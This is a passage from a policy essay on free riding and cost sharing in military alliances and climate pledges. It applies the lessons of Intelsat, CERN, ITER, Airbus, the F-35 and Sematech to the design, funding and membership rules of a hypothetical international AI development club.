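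Alley's 2021 study went beyond NATO to 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. According to PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?*, Alley measured each state's economic weight by its share of its alliance's combined GDP, and found little evidence that members with less weight free ride. Statecraft Lab (2021), where Alley was a research associate, offers two possible reasons. Security may be less of a public good than the theory assumes, or allies may bargain over what each will pay.

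States that spend less after they start to cooperate are not necessarily free riding. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* finds that states with more bilateral defence ties spend less, and attributes this more to efficiency than to free riding. Partners that divide up tasks can buy the same security for less. Similarly, a member of an AI club that closed its national training programme would spend less on AI, but the club exists to make such savings possible.

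### What spending shares measure

Many American critics consider such refinements unnecessary. The Cato Institute (2023) calculates that allies of the United States produce about 36% of the world's output but do only 24% of its military spending, and describes the alliances as transfers from American taxpayers to foreign ones. It quotes President Eisenhower's complaint in 1959 that the Europeans were close to "making a sucker out of Uncle Sam".

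Low spending could also be part of a deal. Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, argues that if European allies appear to free ride, it is because they agreed during the Cold War not to acquire nuclear weapons. On this account, the United States got something it wanted in return for its protection. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* notes that different studies have found that alliances raise defence spending, lower it or leave it unchanged, and argues that the outcome depends on bargaining between the allies.

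It is also hard to decide what to count. NATO's (2026) definition of core defence spending includes pensions for retired soldiers, which do not deter attacks, but excludes civil defence. *An expanded investigation of alliance security free riding* adds peacekeeping, development aid and global health spending to the usual military figures, on the grounds that these also make allies safer.

A better test of free riding would compare what an ally spends with what it would spend without the alliance. Both figures are known in the worked example (none in the alliance, 4 units alone), but nobody can observe what a real country would spend without its alliance. Spending shares are useful for checking whether a member has kept a promise, but they are weak evidence of whether it is exploiting its partners.

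### NATO since the 5% pledge

In 2014, NATO members agreed to aim for defence spending of 2% of GDP. At their 2025 summit in The Hague, they raised the target to 5% by 2035, with 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related spending such as infrastructure and cyber defence. Each ally must submit annual plans, and NATO will review progress in 2029. Spain endorsed the goal but said it could meet its military obligations for less, according to the Associated Press' *NATO chief demands allies present credible plans to reach defense spending targets* (2026).

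The United States, the largest ally, no longer spends the biggest share of its income on defence. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), which uses NATO's estimates for 2026, puts Lithuania at 5.33% of GDP, Estonia at 5.11%, Latvia at 4.92% and Poland at 4.68%. The American share has fallen from 3.71% in 2014 to about 3.2%, according to The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026). Slovenia, at 1.61%, is the only ally expected to miss even the old target of 2%.

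The public-good model alone cannot explain the Baltic figures. Estonia is closer to the threat, but its economy is so small that the total value it puts on defence must still be far below America's, so the model predicts that it will pay nothing. The joint-product model explains the figures better, because Estonian troops and air defences protect Estonia first. Plümper and Neumayer's finding about distance from the Soviet bloc also fits the joint-product model.

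The United States still pays more than its share, though by less than it once did. The ICDS figures and an American spending rate of 3.2% of GDP imply that the United States has a little over half of the alliance's GDP in 2026 and accounts for 57% of its military spending. In Olson and Zeckhauser's data for 1960, it had 63% of the allies' national income and 74% of their military budgets.

The pledges themselves may not have achieved much. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) reports that three allies met the 2% target in 2014, when they agreed on it, and only seven did in 2022, although total spending by the European allies and Canada rose by a third over the period. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the same countries increased their spending by 54% in three years, adjusted for inflation. American pressure probably helped,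 but the United States had also applied it in the years when most allies missed the target. It is too early to judge the 5% pledge.

Self-reported figures can also overstate what members spend. Estimates published in early 2026 showed every ally with armed forces reaching 2% in 2025. DW listed Albania, the Czech Republic and Slovenia among those that had barely reached that level. According to ICDS, later figures based on actual spending instead of plans put the three at 1.48%, 1.86% and 1.57%.

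### Cheap riding on the climate

Small countries have more to gain from cheap riding when their contributions bring them little private benefit. This is truer of cutting greenhouse gases than of defence, because almost all of the climate benefit from one country's cuts goes to others. Chen and Zeckhauser examined the pledges states made before the 2015 Paris climate conference. They converted each pledge into tonnes of carbon cut, relative to a forecast of the country's emissions without the pledge, and divided the result by national income.

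Countries with smaller economies promised smaller emissions cuts relative to their income. Across 106 nations, the rank correlation between national income and the cut promised per dollar of income was 0.343, which was statistically significant. Vulnerability to climate change did not make small countries promise more. When Chen and Zeckhauser controlled for income per person, vulnerability and pollution, the correlation fell to about 0.11 across the 66 countries with enough data, and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. When they also controlled for public concern about the environment, only 30 countries remained, and the correlation was about 0.17.

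Part of the result may come from how Chen and Zeckhauser treated missing numbers. Roughly a third of the 158 pledges included no specific figure. They ranked these below every pledge that had one, and ranked countries that made no pledge lower still. If small states were more likely to leave out figures, perhaps because they had few officials to calculate them, this ranking would exaggerate how much they free rode. The pledges are also promises, not actual cuts.

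Still, the climate and NATO findings are easy to reconcile. Estonia gets a good deal of security for itself from its own army, while Laos gets almost no climate benefit from its own emission cuts. Small members can be expected to contribute when doing so brings them a benefit they could not otherwise have.

### Where an AI club differs from an alliance

An alliance cannot easily stop protecting a member that falls behind on its payments. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that once NATO is defending Germany and France, defending Belgium as well costs almost nothing, and abandoning it would only help the enemy. An AI club, by contrast, could measure how much each member uses its model and suspend a member's access.

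Suppose Q in the worked example is now the quality of a model instead of the amount of defence. If the club can exclude the small state, the state's alternative is to buy 4 units for itself, for a net benefit of 1.5. It would then pay up to 9.0 for access to a model of quality 14, so the club could ask it for 4. In the alliance, where it already had 10 units for free, it would have paid at most 1.35 to go from 10 to 14.

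But if the small state could download a free model of quality 10, the most it would pay for access would fall back to 1.35, the same as in the alliance.

The club must also be willing to carry out its threat of suspension. Suppose that, once the model is trained, a member that owes $2 billion offers only $500 million, and its use of the model would cost the club $100 million. The club would be $400 million better off accepting the offer than suspending the member, but other members would then see that they could underpay too. It is safer to collect the money before training starts, when a shortfall means a smaller model for everybody. Suspension would be useless against a member that already held its own copy of the weights.

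Members can also contribute too little in ways that do not appear in any budget. A state could pay its fee in full but keep its best researchers at home, or spend too little on guarding the club's secrets.

Safety work has the opposite problem from access, because a lower risk of catastrophe protects even members that pay nothing towards it. Suppose ten equal members each value the club's safety work at v ln Q, where Q is total spending on it, and decide separately how much to spend. Once the total reaches v, no member gains by spending more, so the club spends only what one state would have spent alone. The total that would be best for the ten together is 10v. Under these assumptions, adding members leaves safety spending unchanged and increases the shortfall. The calculation also leaves out the benefit to states outside the club.

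This is probably too gloomy. A national institute that tests AI models gives its government expertise and some warning of threats to its own citizens, and private benefits like these keep Estonia's defence budget high. Governments that were very afraid of AI might also keep spending regardless of what others spent, as allies do in all-out war. But if members set their safety budgets separately, work that benefits all states equally, such as research on how to control very capable models, is likely to get the least money.

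### Making members pay

The most direct remedy is to fix each member's share of the cost in advance. NATO has done this since its early years for common facilities such as pipelines and supply depots. Each ally pays a negotiated percentage of every project but pays for its own forces in full. Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960 show that these two burdens were divided differently among the allies.

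| Share of the NATO total, around 1960 | National income | Military budgets | Common facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 74% | 37% |
| Britain | 9% | 8% | 10% |
| West Germany | 8% | 4% | 14% |
| Belgium | 1.4% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Denmark | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

Smaller economies tended to pay a larger share of their income towards the common facilities than bigger ones did, with a rank correlation of −0.54. The formula only partly explains this. Many of the smaller allies also had private reasons to pay, because the facilities were in continental Europe, brought in foreign currency and eventually became the property of the host country.

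Fixed percentages work because they change the price each member pays per unit. If the large ally in the example pays 10/14 of the cost of every unit and the small ally pays 4/14, each wants a total of 14 units. Neither can save the full cost of a unit by leaving the purchase to the other.

There is less evidence that states will accept such a formula for large sums. NATO's common funds came to about $5.2 billion in 2025, according to CSIS, while NATO put its members' total core defence spending at more than $1.4 trillion. An AI club would have to raise most of its budget by formula. A formula also does not guarantee payment. Olson and Zeckhauser found that, among 97 UN members in 1961, those with larger economies came closer to paying their quotas in full, or exceeded them by more. However, the UN had no benefit as valuable as a frontier model to withhold from members that underpaid.

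Charges for use are harder to evade, because a member that does not pay gets no chip time. But a price that covers only the cost of each answer does not help fund training. A higher price would cover some of the training cost, but some members would switch to cheaper models and others would use the club's model less than they should. Members that used the model little would also pay little for safety, although they would benefit from it as much as anyone. A club could solve most of these problems by charging a fixed annual fee for training and safety, and charging separately for use.

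Tying votes to payment makes influence a private benefit of contributing. This would appeal most to members who are close to having enough votes to change the outcome. If two allies have 10 and 4 votes and decisions require a simple majority, the smaller ally loses every disagreement, so its votes give it no influence. Olson and Zeckhauser add that members who get the policies they want value the alliance more and contribute more, while those who concede contribute less. Tying votes to payment could therefore raise the largest members' contributions and lower everyone else's. A higher majority threshold would give smaller contributors some influence but slow decisions.

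Small states could increase their weight by joining as a bloc, as Olson and Zeckhauser suggested for NATO's smaller members. In the simple model, three states that each have v = 4 would have v = 12 as a bloc and would pay for all 12 units themselves. The EU might join an AI club as a single member for this reason, if its governments could agree on how to divide the bill.

Contributions in kind, such as chips, electricity or researchers, may be the easiest to obtain because the contributor keeps the skills, and usually the equipment, at home. Chen and Zeckhauser count such private benefits among the reasons states contribute. But contributions in kind are also easy to inflate. A government could build a data centre it wanted anyway, use it mainly for its own companies and report the full cost as its contribution. NATO's revised figures for 2025 show that even simple budget numbers can mislead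 when members supply them. The club would need to value contributions itself, for example by counting the chip hours it received.

A fixed fee due before training, combined with a charge for use, looks like the best option for a club that can withhold its model. A set percentage of the fee should go to safety, so that no member can pay for access without also paying for safety. In-kind contributions could count towards the fee, at a value set by the club.

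None of this would work well against a member the club could not do without. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the American defence secretary said the United States' annual NATO dues would depend on whether other countries met their spending targets. Smaller allies cannot make a comparable threat if the United States falls short. Similarly, if the state that hosted an AI club's main data centre stopped paying, suspending it could cut off the other members' access. A second site in another country would reduce this risk, but the club would have to pay for it.

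## What earlier joint technology projects show about membership

Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite network, depended from the start on the United States, which had the satellites, the rockets and most of the long-distance telephone traffic. The other founders accepted American control in 1964 in return for a promise to renegotiate, and by 1973 they had cut American voting power sharply.

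### Intelsat's founding terms

The United States could pay for the Intelsat satellite network without partners, but it needed other governments' cooperation to connect calls abroad. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that Comsat, the private company Congress created to represent the country, raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any other government had signed the agreement. Each call over the network needed a ground station at both ends, and other governments controlled the foreign sites and had a say over radio frequencies. Washington also wanted developing countries to join an American-led network before the Soviet Union could offer one.

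The United States first negotiated the Intelsat satellite agreement with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. American officials kept the talks out of the United Nations because they expected developing countries to insist on one vote per state. The small group reached agreement two years after Congress passed the law that created Comsat.

The agreement gave each of the 19 founding states a quota based on its expected share of international telephone traffic. According to *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), the United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and the Vatican 0.05%. A state's quota was its share of the costs, ownership and votes. On the initial estimate of $200 million, the United States owed $122 million and the Vatican $100,000.

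The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out the voting rules. The United States could win an ordinary vote alone. On fourteen important matters, a proposal needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's votes. If members still disagreed after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points for some of these matters, including budgets and major contracts needed to reach global coverage. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so with their support the United States could then override all the European members, who had 30.5%.

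Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN body that coordinates radio frequencies, could join later. Newcomers' combined quotas could not exceed 17%, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion. The American quota therefore could not fall below about 50.6%. This removed one reason to keep newcomers out, since they would help pay without threatening American control.

Under the agreement, a member could decline to pay its share of any costs above $200 million. Other members could then take over that share, and the quota of the member that declined would shrink accordingly. A member that paid late owed 6% interest and lost its rights after three months.

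Everyone who used Intelsat's satellites paid a charge per unit of capacity, which covered running costs, repayment of the capital and a return on it. Members received the repayment and return in proportion to their quotas, so those that used more than their quota compensated those that used less. Members could also use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only to make equipment for Intelsat's system.

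### Renegotiation and decline

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. But by 1972 the United States was providing 52% of the capital, while 92% of Intelsat's spending went to American suppliers.

The United States also restricted help for foreign communications satellites that might compete with Intelsat. European governments, unsure whether it would launch their satellites, decided in 1973 to build their own rocket, Ariane, which later took most of the world's commercial launch market. American control of launches held back competitors for a few years, but it also gave America's partners a reason to compete with it.

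Intelsat had about 69 members when the promised renegotiation began in 1969, according to an oral history in the COMSAT History Project. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which took effect in 1973, changed most of the founding terms.

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' shares | Forecast traffic | Actual use |
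| American votes | 61%, falling to no less than about 50.6% | No more than 40% |
| Important decisions | 12.5 points beyond the American vote, or sometimes 8.5 | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four board members, or all but three board members |
| Management | Comsat | International staff, after a transition to 1979 |
| Contracts | Best bid, with ties shared out by quota | Best bid, with ties decided so as to encourage worldwide competition |
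| Competing international systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

With 40% of the votes, the United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority. But a decision could also pass if all but three board members supported it, so no member had a veto.

Intelsat then grew to include most states. GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996) counted 139 members. Joining was cheap for a small country because its share of the costs depended on how much it used the system. Existing members gained too, since every new country gave their customers more people to call. An AI model does not become more useful to France when Portugal starts using it, so Intelsat's growth is weak evidence that an AI club should be large.

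Non-members could use Intelsat's satellites at the same rates as members. The OECD reported in the 1990s that Intelsat had 135 member countries, but that about 220 countries, territories and other entities used its system. Non-members did not get votes, investment returns or technical information. Intelsat could allow this wider use because the charges repaid its investors whether or not the users were members.

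The large membership became a handicap once Intelsat faced serious competition. Fibre-optic cables served 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 by 1996, and carried telephone calls with less delay than satellites did. Intelsat had to charge the same rates worldwide, so it could not cut prices only where it had competitors. Many members also complained that reaching consensus among so many governments took too long.

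Some governments protected Intelsat from competition. Its investors in many countries were state telephone companies, many of which also decided which satellite operators could enter the market. Satellite companies told GAO that some countries licensed ground stations only if they used Intelsat's satellites. When a club's members own its product and also regulate its competitors, they have an obvious incentive to restrict competition in the same way.

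Hecker (2005) told Congress in *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* that slow decision-making helped persuade Intelsat's members to privatise it. They transferred the business to a private company in 2001. The treaty organisation, now called ITSO, still has 149 members, who pay nothing. It oversees the public service obligations of SES, the satellite company that bought Intelsat in 2025.

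### Five other projects

Other joint projects divided costs and control differently. CERN, ITER and the F-35 fighter programme are agreements between governments, while Airbus and the American chipmakers' research consortium Sematech began as partnerships of companies with public support.

| Project | Who could join | How members shared costs | Who decided | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
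| CERN | European states and, since 2010, others | By national income | Member states, with one vote each | Nearly all the results |
| ITER | China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the US | About 45% from the EU and 9% from each of the others, mostly in parts | A council of members, usually by consensus | Published science, but no automatic rights to inventions |
| Airbus, 1970–2001 | Aircraft makers from France, West Germany, Spain and Britain | By ownership share, with government loans | The partner companies | Aircraft at market prices |
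| F-35 | The US and eight allies | By paid tier, with the US paying most | The US, after consulting partners | Aircraft, if Washington approved the sale |
| Sematech | American-owned chipmakers | 1% of chip sales, between $1 million and $15 million, matched by the US government | A board of member companies | Better equipment from the same suppliers |

CERN gives away most of what it produces. Its founding convention requires it to publish its results, and in 1993 it put the software behind the World Wide Web in the public domain. Members keep paying partly because they receive private benefits, such as contracts, training for their engineers and a say in which machines to build. Many American physicists have worked at CERN even though the United States is not a member. The United States did, however, contribute more than $500 million towards the main particle collider.

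Charging by income makes payments predictable, but a member's payments may not match its benefits. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, notes that Italians make up 16.1% of CERN's personnel and Germans 9.3%, although Germany has the larger economy. He suggests charging members of a joint AI research body by the number of researchers they have there. This would tie payment to use, as Intelsat did, but it would also discourage members from sending researchers, which an AI club short of talent should avoid.

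CERN has also been lenient with a member that could not pay. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece had to choose between paying its CERN fees and funding its own research institutes. CERN temporarily suspended the fees and let Greece stay. A club can afford to be lenient with a small contributor, especially when serving one more user adds little to its costs.

ITER's members contribute mainly by making parts of the reactor. Each member wanted its own companies to learn how to build fusion equipment, so the members divided up even closely related parts. Six of the seven made superconductor for one set of magnets, while Europe and South Korea split the main sections of the reactor vessel. Engineers in southern France must assemble the parts, and in 2022 they found that some vessel sections did not match closely enough to weld as planned.

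In 2006, ITER's planners expected the reactor to cost about €5 billion to build and to start operating in 2016. In 2024, they proposed starting research operations in 2034, and the cost had by then passed €20 billion. This was partly because nobody had built a fusion reactor of this size before, and partly because members contributed parts in kind, which made delays harder to fix. When a design changed, managers had to negotiate with the member making the part and could not simply move the work to a faster supplier.

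Airbus had fewer partners and had to sell its product. Britain made the wings, Germany much of the fuselage and Spain the tail, while France assembled most of the aircraft. The British government withdrew in 1969, but the British manufacturer Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a supplier because the others needed its wings. A company with a scarce skill could thus take part without owning a share. Hawker Siddeley's successor became a full partner ten years later, with a 20% share.

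The partners were also Airbus' suppliers, and each could hide its true costs from the others. They merged most of their operations into a single company in 2001, but the old division of labour survived. In 2006, Airbus found that wiring for its A380 airliner did not fit, partly because German and French engineers had used incompatible versions of the same design software. The resulting delays cut its expected profits by nearly €5 billion. Airbus had still overtaken its American competitor Boeing in aircraft deliveries in 2003, so a divided project can succeed with enough time and public support.

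### Paid tiers and the removal of Turkey

The F-35 programme sold membership in tiers, with higher tiers bringing more influence over the aircraft's requirements and more staff in the programme office. Britain paid about $2 billion towards development, Italy about $1 billion and the Netherlands about $800 million. Canada, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Turkey paid roughly $100 million to $200 million each. All partners could compete for contracts, and they avoided a development surcharge that outside buyers might have to pay.

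No tier gave partners control of the aircraft's software. The United States refused to share the source code even with Britain, so partners depended on the United States for major upgrades.

In July 2019, the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme after it took delivery of a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that operating the system alongside the F-35 would help Russia learn how to detect the jet. The United States could keep Turkey's first jets because they were still in Arizona, where Turkish pilots were training.

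Expelling Turkey from the F-35 program was expensive because Turkish companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. The Pentagon expected to spend at least $500 million finding new suppliers, and it kept buying some Turkish parts in the meantime. Giving a member important work therefore partly protects it from expulsion. This protection could reassure states that fear the club's leader, but it would also weaken any threat to punish a member that broke the rules.

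### Work in proportion to payment

Governments that pay for a joint project usually want their own companies' share of the work to be similar to their share of the funding. European space officials call this *juste retour*, or fair return. A minister can defend a payment more easily if most of the money comes back as jobs. The companies also gain skills they can use elsewhere.

The drawback is that contracts do not always go to the best bidder. Suppose two states split the cost of a project equally. Companies in the first state could do all the work for $10 billion, while companies in the second would charge 20% more. If each state's companies do half the work, the second half costs $6 billion instead of $5 billion, and the total rises to $11 billion. Each state then pays $5.5 billion instead of $5 billion.

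The second state will accept the higher bill if the $6 billion of work is worth more to it than the extra $500 million. The first state would prefer competitive contracts, but if its partner would leave under them, it would have to pay $10 billion alone or give up the project. Fair return can therefore be worth its cost when it brings in a state that would not otherwise contribute.

Some rules for sharing contracts among members cost less than others. Intelsat's founding agreement allowed quotas to affect contract awards only when bids were comparable in price, quality and delivery. CERN lets some bidders from countries with too few contracts match the lowest price if their own bid is within 20% of it. This steers work towards those countries without raising the price CERN pays. ITER's members divided up the work before building began, which left much less room for competition.

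The example also leaves out the effect of delay. An AI model that arrives two years late may be worth little more than one that anyone can download, whereas a particle collider can still make the same discoveries after the same delay.

### Did Sematech's members free ride?

Fourteen American chipmakers founded Sematech in 1987, when Japanese companies were taking over much of their market. They spent about $200 million a year on joint research, half of it from the US government. Sematech first planned to develop manufacturing processes, but its members were reluctant to share their best methods with competitors. It turned to improving the equipment they all bought, which also helped nonmembers that used the same suppliers.

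Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested whether joining Sematech changed how much companies spent on research. They compared research spending relative to sales at members and at other American chipmakers, before and after 1987. They controlled for lasting differences between companies and for changes that affected the whole industry in a given year. They estimated that Sematech led its members to cut research spending by about 9%, or roughly $300 million a year.

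The companies cut their research spending by more than Sematech's entire budget. Total research spending therefore fell, even counting the government's money, so the companies had done more than move money from their own laboratories to a shared one.

Irwin and Klenow considered two reasons why companies might join Sematech. Membership could have committed them to research they would otherwise have left to competitors, which should have raised their spending, or let them share results instead of repeating the same experiments, which should have lowered it. They estimated that membership lowered spending, which fits the second explanation, in which members could get the same knowledge for less money.

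Free riding could also reduce spending. A company might have cut its own research because it expected to learn from the others, even if this left the group with less knowledge. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring what the research produced. American chipmakers regained market share in the early 1990s, which counts against a serious loss of useful research, but trade policy and changes in demand also helped them.

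The fee formula left little room for free riding on the joint budget, since members could not choose what to pay, though the $15 million limit favoured the largest companies, which paid less than 1% of their chip sales. Members could more easily hold back knowledge, and did so when they refused to share their processes. It therefore seems more likely that most of the fall came from avoiding duplicate work, with some free riding in the research that members kept to themselves.

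The comparison has weaknesses. The sample included few companies, and those that joined may have differed from the rest in ways that changed over time. Non-members may also have responded to Sematech. If they spent more to keep up, the estimated cut would be too large, and if they spent less because they benefited from better equipment, it would be too small.

An AI club could look for this kind of free riding by checking whether members disclosed failed experiments and sent good researchers, and whether the joint model improved faster than their separate projects had.

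### What international organisations can raise

An AI club would need more money than most international organisations have ever had. Curl reviewed the budgets of 20 such organisations, which range from $10 million a year for the UN's climate science panel to $3 billion for the International Space Station. He estimates that a joint AI research body would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and doubts that it could match private companies' computing resources. The earlier rough estimate of $16 billion a year for a developer like Anthropic is more than five times the space station's budget.

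Membership fees would be a safer source of funding than donations. More than 75% of the World Health Organization's budget comes from voluntary contributions, and critics accuse it of trying to please its donors. Curl recommends that an AI organisation be able to perform its core functions even if every voluntary contribution stopped. For a club that trains models, those functions would have to include the full training run, because a half-finished run is of little use.

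Budgets of this kind may understate what a club could raise, because most of these organisations have little to sell. The International Organization for Standardization earns nearly a third of its revenue from royalties on its standards, an unusually high share. Intelsat sold a valuable service and could repay its members' capital from user charges. An AI club could do the same if people would pay for its model. Members would still have to provide the money first and bear the loss if a competitor released a better model before they had recovered their money.

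### Which lessons carry over to AI

The United States could expel Turkey from the F-35 program and keep the jets, but an AI club could not recover model weights from an expelled member, which could keep a copy. Intelsat is the better precedent for a club that wants to be able to expel members, because its members shared satellites that one manager operated.

Intelsat took two years to negotiate, which is quick for a treaty but would be slow for AI. If training costs kept growing at their recent rate, a budget that covered one leading training run when talks began would cover only about a sixth of one when they ended. This favours starting with a small group and temporary terms, and including a rule for raising more money. Intelsat let willing members pay more in return for a larger share, and the same rule would let an AI club expand its budget without waiting for every parliament to approve.

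A club led by the United States could copy Intelsat's speed more easily than a club of middle powers, because Intelsat began with a member that already had the technology. Airbus is the closer precedent for the middle powers, since its founders were trying to catch up with American companies. Airbus took 29 years from its first delivery to overtake Boeing. Airliners stay in production for decades, so it had time to improve and sell each design. But if an AI club took several years to reach today's frontier, the leading developers would have moved past it by then.

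A promise to renegotiate may also protect members less in AI. Intelsat's founders all expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen the other members' bargaining position. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if its dominance in AI is growing. Its partners would also have less power to hold it to its promise. They would be safer if the founding agreement set a date when a limit on the largest member's votes took effect automatically.

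Fair return would do the least damage if it applied to work that a club can easily separate from the main training run. Members could host data centres for running the finished model, supply electricity or test the model in their own languages. The club could then choose the site and staff for the training run on merit. Some governments would get less prestigious work than they wanted, and a few might refuse to join.

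## Whom to admit, and on what terms

The founders of an AI club could judge an applicant by what it would contribute, whether it controls something they cannot do without, whether it can keep secrets, whether it shares their political values, or how dangerous it would be outside the club. These tests favour different states. For a US-led club, China would be among the strongest candidates on contribution, control of something essential, and danger if excluded, but it would fail on secrecy and political values.

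### Five tests for admission

Under club theory, a club should admit a state if the money, chips, electricity and researchers it contributes are worth more than the crowding it causes. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) could offer money and cheap energy, India could offer engineers, and China could contribute more than either.

A state's control of a bottleneck depends on what it could withhold, which may have little to do with its size. The Netherlands would pay only a small part of a club's budget, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the goods under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59.

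A club that cared most about secrecy might begin with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose members have shared secrets for decades. One that cared most about values would look for democracies, because members have to agree on what the model may do, and each could use it against its own citizens. If the main concern were the danger a state would pose if left out, the club would favour hostile states, since they are the most likely to build a rival model, steal the club's model or help its competitors.

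The table gives rough judgments of four hard cases from the point of view of a US-led club.

| | Contribution | Bottleneck | Secrets | Democratic values | Danger if left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Large | Yes, advanced chips | Mixed, as a main target of Chinese spies | Yes | Low |
| China | Very large | Yes, rare earths and other minerals | No | No | Very high |
| India | Mainly people | No | Mixed, given its defence ties with Russia | Yes, though critics see them weakening | Low for now |
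| UAE | Mainly money and energy | No | Doubtful, given its business ties with China | No | Moderate |

Taiwan would be an easy choice if China did not claim it. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a club would want a guaranteed share of them. But China treats Taiwan's membership of any intergovernmental body as a challenge to its claim, so admitting Taiwan as an equal would probably end any hope of admitting China.

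India uses the same Russian air defence system that led the United States to remove Turkey from the F-35 programme. If American officials applied the same standard to an AI club, India would not meet the club's secrecy requirements, even though many of those officials see India as an essential partner against China.

The UAE's case suggests that a state can become more trustworthy to gain admission. American officials worried for years that the Emirati AI company G42 would pass technology to its Chinese partners. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. A club could set similar conditions, though a change in a government's loyalties is harder to verify than the replacement of equipment.

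Founders would have to weigh these tests against one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that an applicant would save existing members $2 billion a year but add 3 percentage points to the annual chance of a leak that would cost them $40 billion. The expected loss is $1.2 billion a year, so the founders should admit it. If it added 6 points, the expected loss would be $2.4 billion and they should refuse. But if the applicant would otherwise start a rival project that members would pay $1 billion a year to avoid, the benefit of admitting it would rise to $3 billion and they should accept it.

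The founders could also admit the state on narrower terms. If it bought access to the model without handling the weights, it might add only 1 percentage point to the chance of a leak, at an expected cost of $400 million. Secrecy is therefore a much stronger reason to restrict who holds the weights than to restrict who can use the model.

### What theories of membership predict

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) assume that states choose an institution's rules to suit the problem they want to solve. They expect membership to be more restrictive when states are strongly tempted to break an agreement, because each unreliable member makes cooperation less worthwhile for the rest. They expect the same when states are unsure of one another's intentions. Meeting a demanding entry requirement then signals that a state intends to comply, because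 a state that planned to cheat would be less willing to meet it.

Membership is likely to be broader when the main dispute is over how to divide the gains, because more members make more trades possible. One state might accept fewer votes in return for more computing time, while another might give up computing time in return for hosting a data centre.

All three conditions apply to AI. A member could gain a great deal by secretly copying the weights, and its partners could not rule this out, so the group that holds the weights should be small. But states will also argue over who gets the profits and computing time, which is a reason to include more of them in the bargaining. Functional federalism, with a different membership for each task, would allow a small group to hold the weights and a larger one to bargain over the profits and computing time.

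Restrictive entry can also antagonise the states left out. In *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, Kydd (2001) argued that NATO's entry requirements encouraged Eastern European applicants to settle disputes with their neighbours, which built trust among them, but that expansion also risked damaging trust with Russia. An AI club of American allies would face the same problem with China.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue for beginning with the states that want the deepest cooperation and admitting others later. To see why the order matters, suppose five states would ideally spend $10 million, $9 million, $4 million, $3 million and $2 million a year each on guarding the club's secrets. If all five found the club and decide by majority vote, they will settle on the median, $4 million. But if the first two found it alone, they can set the figure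 at $9 million and require both founders to agree to any cut. The third state can then join only by spending $9 million, which it will do if membership is valuable enough.

The European Union grew in roughly this way. Six states founded its predecessor, and later applicants had to adopt the rules already in force. This lets founders avoid the problem that Alesina and colleagues identified, in which each newcomer shifts the median, as long as newcomers cannot easily rewrite the founding rules.

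This strategy has two weaknesses for AI. It depends on having something valuable to withhold from latecomers, which a club of middle powers might not have at first. It also assumes that latecomers can tolerate the wait. A state that joined the European project in its third decade could still influence it, but a state that joined an AI club three years late might find that the founders had already made the decisions it cared about.

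Both theories assume that members choose partners who suit the task. Christina Davis, in *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), argues that they often choose for foreign policy reasons instead. Many organisations leave their entry terms vague, which gives members room to do so. The World Trade Organization, for example, admits a state "on terms to be agreed". Davis expects members to use this discretion to reward states that share their foreign policy and to shut out rivals, even in organisations that deal only with trade or finance.

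Davis and Pratt (2021), in *The forces of attraction*, studied 231 economic organisations between 1949 and 2014 and found that states were more likely to belong to an organisation if they had military alliances with its members. In a model that compared economic and geopolitical explanations, geopolitical alignment accounted for nearly half of the membership decisions. Davis and Wilf (2017) similarly found that democracies, and states with foreign policies close to those of existing members, tended to join the world trade system sooner.

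These studies cannot fully separate members' choices from applicants' choices. A state may share few organisations with its rivals because they rejected it or because it never applied. Allies also tend to share other traits, such as geography and colonial history, and statistical controls may not capture all of them. The finding is still striking because a hostile member could do only limited damage in these organisations. Political alignment should matter more in a club whose product has military uses.

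An AI club might publish technical requirements for admission and still choose its members on political grounds. States that met the requirements and were turned away would have reason to think the leading member was granting admission as a favour.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out detailed terms for Intelsat for AGI, including a draft treaty. The project would have nine founders: the Five Eyes countries, chosen because they already share sensitive information, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because they are essential to making chips. The proposal thus uses both the secrecy test and the bottleneck test. France meets neither, so it is not a founder, although it has nuclear weapons and one of the few serious AI developers outside the United States and China.

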